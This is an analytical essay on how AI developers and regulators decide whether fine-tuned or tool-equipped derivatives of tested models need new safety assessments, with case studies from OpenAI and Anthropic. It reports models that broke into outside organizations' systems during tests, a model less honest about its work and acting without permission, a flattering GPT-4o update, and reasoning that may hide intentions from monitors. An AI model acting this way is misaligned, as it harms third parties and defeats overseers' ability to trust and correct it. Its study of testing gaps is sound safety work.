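- a change in an existing model's deployment, such as a significant new feature, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
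- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

A footnote to the last example contains the exemption. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold and then distills it, fine-tunes it or quantizes it (compresses it by rounding its weights), the new model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. "Safety measures" could mean safeguards, tests or both. But the footnote is in the section on which systems to test, so a team could reasonably read it as permission to skip testing.

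The exemption is more reasonable than the evidence on lost refusals may suggest, because OpenAI runs these capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best scaffolds it has. If that version can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a derivative doesn't become able to help just because fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. Only a gain in capability would make it dangerous in this sense, and the footnote has an exception for that. A derivative that readily helps with ordinary fraud may be a serious problem, but this framework doesn't cover it.

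The footnote is harder to reconcile with another part of the same document, where OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling," because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. Under the footnote, a derivative made a year after the original's tests is covered by a finding that evaluators reached with year-old methods. OpenAI promises to follow new methods and reassess as needed, but the footnote sets no time limit on using the original's finding.

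The exemption also covers fewer models as models improve. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Sol as High for cybersecurity by August 2026 (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), so derivatives of Sol don't qualify. For them, the main question is whether the safeguards work. In the framework, OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because it can reuse what it already has. That expectation is weaker than the one about capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests after fine-tuning or adding a tool, and Anthropic's coding safeguards reduced successful attacks much more on one Claude model than on another.

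These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for the first time.

### OpenAI's lighter checks

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements, and kept the first as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, OpenAI updates the safety report of a model subject to EU law when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities and a new use or integration that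 materially increases risk. The second example could cover adding a browser to a model whose weights haven't changed.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

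Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model, to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. These tests could remedy the main weakness of the derivative exemption, since a quick test can supply the reason for suspicion that the exemption requires. But the policy says only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, so a team could skip them without breaking it.

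A less conspicuous provision may be more useful. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records why and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. In the browsing example, the record for the original model could include the assumption that the model has no access to the open web. The person who asked two weeks before launch whether the browsing version needed tests would then have an answer written by people who weren't facing that deadline.

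### From numbers to judgment

In their early policies, all three companies used numerical thresholds for effective compute to decide when to test again. Effective compute combines how much computing power went into training with how efficiently the training methods used it.

| Company | Early trigger for new tests | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twofold rise in effective compute (2023) | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards reports don't address (2025) |
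| Anthropic | Fourfold rise, or three months (2023), later six months (2024), of improvements after training | Release of a "significantly more capable" model (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance (2025) |

The later triggers require more judgment. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a risk assessment for a new frontier model's first external release, and another for a later version only if that version meets the condition in the table. Someone at the company must decide, for example, whether adding a browser counts as a meaningful new capability.

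Anthropic partly explains its change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which records that testing every three months forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and that the delay had let staff improve their elicitation. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. A flaw missed in a rushed test would affect every derivative that relied on the result, so there was a case for testing less often but better.

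Another advantage of the numerical triggers, though, was that they didn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem. If fine-tuning the browsing version took 1% as much computing power as training the original, it would fall far short of a fourfold rise, even if it changed the model's behavior a great deal. The six-month limit would still have required new tests eventually. For new generations of models, the two triggers might have required tests after about the same amount of time. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, and at that rate a fourfold rise takes seven to eight months.

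Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all publicly deployed models. A public release requires its own analysis only if Anthropic judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analyzed publicly. The policy doesn't define "significantly."

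The new model is compared with all of those models, not just the one it was made from. A derivative of a small model could therefore improve enormously without triggering an analysis, as long as it remained less capable than the flagship. This rule relies on the argument from the strongest version, which can work for capabilities but not for propensities. Anthropic's trigger for models it uses only internally is broader. It depends on whether a model could pose significantly greater risks, so a worse propensity could count.

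The regular Risk Report limits how long a public derivative can go unexamined, but only loosely. Each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could go uncovered for about seven months, until the next report, or never be covered if Anthropic withdrew it first. These are minimum requirements, and Anthropic also publishes system cards when it releases models.

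Risk Reports must assess each model they cover, but Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings." This is a better rule than a plain exemption because Anthropic has to write down why the models are similar, and a reviewer can then challenge its reasons. The policy doesn't specify what evidence is enough. A good justification for grouping the browsing version with the original would have to address the browser as well as the shared weights.

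Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier Anthropic models as one of four arguments that the models covered in its misalignment chapter are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The other arguments concern how Anthropic trained the models and what its alignment assessment found. The chapter concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, and has a section of at most two pages on other models. Anthropic also acknowledges in the chapter that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Using results from earlier models as one argument among several is much easier to defend than using them in place of an assessment.

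### The EU's safe reference model

Appendix 2 of the EU's code of practice has the most detailed rule for comparing two models. The developer first needs a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

1. The developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025.
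2. The developer knows enough about the model's characteristics. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The alternative in the first condition means that a model such as o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, could in principle serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full process. Some such provision was probably necessary, since no model could have completed the process before it existed. But it is also a weak point, because the third condition excludes older models with known problems, and a model that was tested less thoroughly is likely to have fewer known problems.

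The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the serious harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
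3. The developer knows of no differences between the models that could be expected to increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the new model's risk is materially higher.

Online copies of the code differ on whether the third test requires a comparison of the models' architecture and affordances. That could matter for the browsing version, because its affordances are what changed. But under either wording, a developer that knew a browser could expose the model to hidden instructions would have reasonable grounds for concern.

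If the developer lacks information about the reference model, it must also allow a wide enough safety margin. This matters most when the reference comes from another company. A reference model can later lose its status, for example if someone discovers a serious flaw. The developer must then find another reference for the newer model or complete the steps it skipped.

A model that passes is exempt from independent external evaluation and some reporting. The exemption from evaluation saves the most work, but it also removes the people best placed to notice that a developer is overconfident about its own model. The developer itself is the first to judge whether the model qualifies.

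Even so, the EU rule is stricter than OpenAI's footnote because someone has to test the new model before it can qualify. The rule may also prevent the long chains of comparisons common among medical devices, because a model that skipped part of the assessment has not completed the full process and so probably can't serve as the next reference.

However, the second test can miss safety differences because benchmark scores mostly reflect capability. A model can match its reference on every benchmark while refusing far fewer harmful requests. Scores from a plain chat setting would also reveal little about a browsing agent. Only the first or third test could then reveal such differences, and both depend largely on what the developer foresees or already knows.

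### When a modified model counts as new

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, further development by the original developer does not legally create a new model. A company that fine-tunes its own model therefore keeps its existing duties, including updating its safety report after a material change.

If a different company does the fine-tuning, it takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original computing power would take 3 × 10^23 operations, which is 3% of the threshold.

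This gives small companies a clear rule and spares them heavy duties, but computing power is a poor measure of how much safety has changed. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning Llama 2 on ordinary instructions weakened its refusals and took a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. A company that did the same to a more powerful model would remain far below the threshold, though other laws might still apply to its product.

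California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide what qualifies.

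OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this law, but the framework doesn't contain the phrase "substantially modified." Its specific triggers for updating reports apply to models subject to EU law. Anthropic addresses statutory requirements in compliance documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

### One agent under all the rules

Suppose a company tested and released a model four months ago, and found it below every High threshold. It has now fine-tuned a copy, using 1% of the original's computing power, and given it a browser and a payment tool. The copy is slightly better at office work. Nobody has tested it for dangerous capabilities, and nobody has a particular reason to worry. If every company's rule applied to this agent, the results would be roughly as follows:

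| Rule | Does the agent need a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Ordinarily no, as a fine-tuned copy. Possibly yes, if the tools make the old reports inapplicable |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | A light test is optional. The report needs an update if the tools materially increase risk |
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | No, because neither the compute limit nor the six-month limit has been reached |
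| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No separate analysis, but the next Risk Report must cover it |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 policy | Yes, if using a browser and making payments are meaningful new capabilities |
| EU code | It must pass the three tests to avoid external evaluation, and the tools make that difficult |
| California | A new transparency report, if the developer considers it "substantially modified" and the model is large enough |

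Only under the 2024 Anthropic policy would two people be sure to agree on the answer, which is no. Under most of the others, the answer depends on how someone describes the agent. For example, OpenAI's exemption covers an agent described as "a fine-tuned copy of a cleared model", but the full framework may apply if the same agent is described as "an existing model with significant new features". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, settles unclear cases, but a team that considers its case clear has no reason to ask the group.

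If the original model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI's exemption would no longer apply. The company would need a safeguards report that covered the agent and identified how severe harm could occur in that deployment. A report written for a chatbot would probably not cover the risk of an agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page, so it would be incomplete for the agent.

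Most of these triggers concern capability, whereas the studies of derivatives mostly found changes in refusals. For the most severe kinds of misuse, focusing on capability is reasonable as long as the original model is too weak to be dangerous. Once the original is capable enough, a derivative can become dangerous without any gain in capability, by refusing less or acting more recklessly.

### Who would notice a gain in capability?

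The main objection to OpenAI's footnote is that it is circular. A derivative doesn't need new measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly, but the surest way to find out whether they have is to test it. If nobody tests it, there is no such reason and the exemption continues to apply.

The reasoning isn't completely circular, because developers also learn about their models in other ways. A team that fine-tunes a model to write code will measure its coding ability, and a large improvement suggests that the model may also be better at hacking. Staff use new versions before release and notice surprising abilities. These signs work best for the gains a team was aiming for and are least reliable for *unexpectedly* large gains, which are the subject of the example the footnote is attached to.

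OpenAI has similarly had trouble from relying on its own estimates. In 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The low estimate had led OpenAI to leave out a precaution that might have corrected it. This case concerned monitoring rather than retesting, and it doesn't show that the model was a derivative of a cleared one.

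The footnote lets a derivative go without precautions when its capabilities are in doubt, but doubt was enough to require them for Astra, another model OpenAI was developing and its most capable. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that, after a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Less than four weeks later, further tests convinced it that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI would have acted later if it had waited for a positive reason to believe this.

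The stakes and the resources required may justify some of that difference. OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed, according to Constantin. OpenAI also releases models more often than it used to, which it gives as one reason for relying on quick automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check that they work. Fully assessing every fine-tuned copy would leave less time for the models that most need attention.

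In an invented example, a company makes 40 derivatives a year and can afford eight full assessments. Two of the derivatives have gained a dangerous capability, which a full assessment detects 90% of the time. A quick automated test costs a twentieth as much, flags 80% of the real gains and wrongly flags 10% of the other derivatives. Staff notice half of the gains without running any tests.

| How the company chooses what to assess fully | Share of dangerous gains found |
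|---|---|
| Eight derivatives at random | 18% |
| Only derivatives that staff suspect | 45% |
| Only derivatives that the quick test flags | 72% |

The last approach fits the budget. Quick tests of all 40 derivatives use as much of it as two full assessments, and they flag between five and six derivatives on average, which the remaining six assessments can usually cover. Limited resources therefore don't justify skipping the quick tests, even though they are a good reason not to assess every derivative fully.

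The result depends on how good the quick test is. If it flagged only half of the gains, it would do no better than the staff's suspicions. A test of a browsing agent could easily be that poor if it left out the browser. The quick test would also miss a loss of refusals unless it included harmful requests, but adding some need not take much work. Fraser and colleagues did this for 150 versions of small models, so a large developer could do it for one browsing version before launch.

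## Have AI developers misjudged versions they did not test?

Company rules leave most decisions about retesting to the developer's judgment. To show that a clean result distorted that judgment, we would need to know what the developer believed before and after seeing the result, but public release records mostly show only what the developer did.

### What would count as direct evidence

Direct evidence would require two written estimates of an untested version's risk, one made by the developer before anyone knew the result for a related model and one made after that model passed. In the browsing example, these were 10% and 2%. If the team had recorded only the 2%, nobody could tell whether the clean result had lowered its estimate or the team had always thought the risk was that low. We would also need independent evidence that 7% was the warranted estimate, such as data on how often tests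 of similar derivatives find new flaws.

Published risk ratings are the closest thing to a record of such misjudgments. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions. But this revision followed bad news rather than a passed evaluation, each rating covers several models, and the scale is too coarse to show whether the revision went too far.

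None of the releases below came with published before-and-after estimates. The main possible explanations for incomplete testing are that the developer had a distorted belief about the risk, made a sound inference from a related model, found testing too expensive, or felt competitive pressure to release quickly.

### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on December 5, 2024. Critics complained that many of the results in its system card came from other versions of the model. The card lists two versions of o1 itself, a near-final one and the released one. Outside testers used the near-final version, and so did OpenAI in its own tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI then trained the model a little more to follow instructions and formats better. It judged that the earlier danger test results still applied, because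 the base model was the same and the changes were small.

Developers rarely state so openly that they are applying one version's result to another. The inference was reasonable, since training a model to follow formats is unlikely to teach it much biology. Such training could weaken refusals, but OpenAI tested those on the released version. The inference could still have been wrong, because a model that follows instructions better may also complete dangerous tasks that it used to fail. Critics also worried that a modest change could one day take a model past a danger threshold, and that a developer that habitually reused old results might not notice.

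Time pressure may have contributed too. The release opened a publicly announced series of twelve daily launches, so a delay for more tests would have been awkward. The card can't show whether OpenAI would have repeated the danger tests with two more weeks.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) did praise the card for comparing the model with and without its protections against misuse. They found that companies rarely tested both versions.

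Developers often test unfinished versions, but they can also check the final one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, covers several 2025 models in its comparison of companies. Anthropic gave outside testers early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared their findings with its own investigations of both the snapshots and the final version. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 and the final launch candidates. xAI told the institute that it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the last round of safety tests.

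### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed mainly at programmers, without a system card. A spokesperson explained that it was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added it to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said the model offered no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. OpenAI also began publishing some of its safety results on a new website, so a missing card doesn't mean that the company had run no tests.

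Heidecke's comparison with o3 relies on the argument from the strongest version, which doesn't cover how a model behaves or how well it resists misuse. Within weeks of GPT-4.1's release, outsiders reported problems with both. SplxAI, a security company, ran about 1,000 simulated test cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses substantially more often than GPT-4o when both were trained on insecure code.

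These findings show that it would have been wrong in some respects to assume GPT-4.1 was as safe as GPT-4o, but they don't show that OpenAI assumed this. When OpenAI explained the missing card, it classified the model but did not estimate its risk. Saving effort is also a weaker explanation for a missing card than for missing tests, because writing up existing results takes fairly little work. A wish to release quickly, or to avoid publishing unflattering results, would explain the missing card just as well as a distorted belief.

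### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had tested this version by running its usual automated evaluations, having staff try it out, and giving it to a small share of users.

In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said that the automated evaluations had generally looked good and that the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Its release process had no evaluation that measured flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the favorable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

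Of these cases, this one looks most like a halo effect. Good scores on the qualities OpenAI had measured seem to have made it more confident about one it hadn't, and to have outweighed the testers' unease. The auditors in O'Donnell and Schultz's experiments similarly became more tolerant of figures that didn't fit. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. This is some evidence of what it believed, though OpenAI gave this account only after the update had failed.

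The cost of testing can't fully explain the decision, because OpenAI already had the testers' warning and chose to go ahead. But users' approval was commercially valuable, so OpenAI may have released a model that people liked while it still had some doubts about the model's behavior. Its published account doesn't rule this out.

### Specialized versions that nobody tests

A developer might also overlook a version that it could easily make but hasn't. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies should train copies of their models specifically for dangerous tasks, such as designing new biological weapons, and test those. A general model might fail such a task while a specially trained copy succeeds. If the company tests only the general model, it will underestimate what somebody could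 do with it.

Adler found that only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and public reports left him unsure that it was doing so. A few months later, OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss before releasing the model for download. It trained copies to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even those stayed below its High threshold.

One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist at release, because people keep building better scaffolds. Adler agreed that scaffolds matter, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

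Another reader was on the team that began planning tests for dangerous capabilities in 2022. He recalled arguing that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. His colleagues agreed, he wrote, but settled on weaker methods for the time being. If he remembers correctly, they knew what the weaker tests would miss and put off the better ones anyway. That suggests they were motivated by cost or convenience rather than a distorted belief, at least at the start. Years later, people who inherited the weaker tests might well have forgotten that the tests were meant to be temporary.

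Customers can sometimes make the untested version themselves. Bowen and colleagues note that Google published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with its protections in place, but let customers fine-tune the model on data of their choice. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so the published results did not cover the most dangerous version a customer could produce.

### Claude Opus 4.1

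Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as an incremental improvement on Opus 4. Its policy at the time did not require it to repeat its tests for severe dangers, because Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than its predecessor. Anthropic ran automated versions of those tests anyway, to track changes in the model's capabilities and check its assumptions. It also retested refusals, and Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. The failure rate fell by more than half, so a team that reused the old figure would have been slightly too pessimistic.

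Competition was intense the week Anthropic released Opus 4.1, since OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Anthropic still tested Opus 4.1, even though its own rules exempted that version. Cost may have influenced which tests it ran, because automated tests are much cheaper than trials with human experts.

Anthropic did extend a different judgment about Opus 4 to other models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They focused on Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing, and discussed later models more briefly. They concluded that the risk was very low and specified which other models this conclusion covered.

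METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked that extension and accepted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the conclusion covers Opus 4.1. METR relied partly on confidential information about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It considered this information, and similar details about how Opus 4 differed from an earlier model, to be the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment. Anthropic added a summary to the public version at METR's request, but readers still can't fully check for themselves how similar the models are.

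The review also led Anthropic to correct its initial claim to METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, which makes monitoring less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion. The inference from one model to a closely related one looks mostly sound, though Anthropic corrected one of the facts behind it only after an outsider asked questions.

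### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's evaluations suggested that the model was more likely to respect safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its written reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which could complete more difficult tasks without human help, in October.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI canceled the release of a new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, pressed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

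A team that had relied on GPT-6 Astra's results would have missed both problems. The new model's version number made the change look small, and its greater capability was no sign that it had become less honest. OpenAI avoided the mistake by testing the new model, and it accepted the commercial cost of acting on the result.

Other decisions from those months suggest that OpenAI was wary of relying too much on good results. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company had slowed the model's release to add safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a clarification added six days after publication, warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." But these decisions followed a summer of widely reported incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's own models,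 so they may be better evidence of how a developer behaves after a scare than after a long run of clean results.

### Incidents that a first search missed

Developers also have to judge records that they haven't checked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Those transcripts included another incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also got into a real organization's systems.

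Anthropic found the missing set while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, so it had been only slightly wrong about where to look. Anthropic attributes the omission to the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, so haste explains it at least as well as overconfidence does.

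Anthropic's first interpretation of the incidents is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Anthropic had written to Congress that the incidents were best explained by a misconfiguration, not by misaligned goals, but later backed away from the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The staff may have sincerely trusted their models too much, but a company writing to lawmakers also has an obvious reason to choose the more reassuring explanation.

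### METR's review of the 2026 risk report

In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

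How far the low risk rating extends to the next model depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well, a successor trained the same way may also be safe. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating offers less reassurance about each more capable successor.

Anthropic's argument from its earlier models has a related weakness. Anthropic reasons that those models had similar training and that it would have noticed severe and pervasive misalignment in them, but noticed none. If its monitoring misses some kinds of misalignment, however, all the earlier models could have passed because of that gap. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples, withheld from the public version, that made them think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

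An invented example shows how much a shared blind spot matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a training method makes every model misaligned, and monitoring normally catches a misaligned model 90% of the time. After one model passes, the risk falls to 1.1%, and after ten pass it is practically zero. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that monitoring can't detect this kind of misalignment. One pass then lowers the risk to 3.0%, and ten passes lower it only to 2.2%. A team that overlooked the possible blind spot would become increasingly overconfident as its models kept passing.

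Evaluators also use earlier models to judge new ones. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, but the model did too well for the tests to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR therefore relied partly on the trend across earlier models to conclude that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Relying on the trend was reasonable because METR had also tested the new model and found its results consistent with that trend.

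Anthropic applied the argument from the strongest version in its February 2026 report, whose case about AI automating research covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", as a METR review (2026) put it. The argument works best for capabilities like this one. A later review suggests that judging the strongest model may be harder than extending that judgment to weaker ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, every weaker model whose safety case relied on that judgment had a smaller safety margin than Anthropic thought.

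### Telling the explanations apart

The GPT-4o update is the best evidence of distortion here, even though it concerns an unmeasured trait and not an untested model. OpenAI had already run its tests and then misread the results, and in such cases it is easiest to tell whether a distorted belief or the cost of testing explains the error. When a developer skips a test, as OpenAI did with the released version of o1, all four explanations remain possible.

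Later tests can show whether an inference would have been accurate. Opus 4.1 was much like Opus 4, while GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in ways that mattered. But these results alone don't show whether a developer that skipped the tests would have been overconfident.

Cost and competitive pressure are the hardest to separate, because for a company racing its competitors, the main drawback of a test is the time it takes. The canceled release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad result can stop a release despite competitive pressure. It is weaker evidence of how often that pressure keeps developers from testing at all.

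Like the accident investigations, these cases can't show how common misjudgments are, because outsiders noticed most of them only when something went wrong, a document was missing, or a company announced an unusual decision.

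## How could the distortion be measured and reduced?

Researchers could run an experiment to find out how a clean result changes people's beliefs, or a company could record its own forecasts and test some of them. A company could also adopt several remedies now, though most of the evidence for them comes from other fields.

### An experiment with practitioners

Researchers would recruit people who evaluate or release AI models and give them all the same file on an untested derivative, such as the browsing version. The file would describe the original model, the fine-tuning data and the new tools. Only one detail would differ between three randomly chosen groups:

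1. The first group reads that the original passed a relevant safety test, and how many flaws that test usually catches.
2. The second reads that the original passed an irrelevant test, such as one of how fast it responds.
3. The third reads nothing about tests.

Everyone then estimates the chance that the derivative has a serious flaw. If the first group gives lower estimates than the third, that is spillover, but much of it may be warranted. The second group provides a cleaner test of distortion, because a model's speed is almost no evidence of its safety. If the second group also gives lower estimates than the third, it is overreacting, whatever the true risk is.

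To separate warranted spillover from distortion in the first group, the researchers also ask for three other probabilities: that the original still has a flaw, that the derivative would inherit one, and that it would gain a new one. The earlier formula combines these into the risk estimate implied by the person's own beliefs. Suppose someone puts the derivative's risk at 2%, but also puts the original's remaining risk at 2%, the chance of inheritance at 90% and the chance of a new flaw at 5%. The last three answers imply a risk of 6.7%, so the first was 4.7 percentage points too low by the person's own reasoning. This check can't detect mistaken inputs, though, so someone who wrongly believes that fine-tuning never adds flaws could still give consistent answers.

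Asking for the three components first might prevent the mistake, so half of each group should give them first and half last. The researchers could also measure how carefully people check the derivative, separately from what they believe about it. They could give everyone 20 of its logs, one of which contains a warning sign, and record how many each person opens.

The number of people needed in each group is:

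*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the study's "power") of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group, or 525 in all. Detecting a difference of 0.18, the higher of the two corrected estimates for moral licensing, takes about 485 per group. Showing that a change in question order removes an effect of 0.3 would take about 1,400 people across the two groups compared.

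In the closest existing study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a disastrous human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the result of a trial. In that trial, 5.2% of novices who could use AI models completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, so the result was reassuring. After learning it, 26 people lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

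That is a modest response, but it can't show whether people overreacted, because nobody knows how large a fall the trial warranted, every participant learned the result, and participants saw each other's forecasts. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so a few high answers could dominate an average. Researchers should therefore compare such estimates on a logarithmic scale.

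People can also answer the conditional questions that the experiment needs. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI models had certain abilities. But some experts give careless answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes one who apparently ignored the baseline for a question, and another who gave the same estimate for every task regardless of difficulty. The experiment should therefore include a few questions that check whether people are paying attention.

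### A field study inside a company

An experiment with an invented file can't show what people do when a real launch is at stake. A company could study its own decisions as follows:

1. Before the original model's results arrive, staff record the chance that each planned derivative would fail a particular full test.
2. They record a second forecast after the original passes.
3. The company then picks derivatives at random and gives them the full test.

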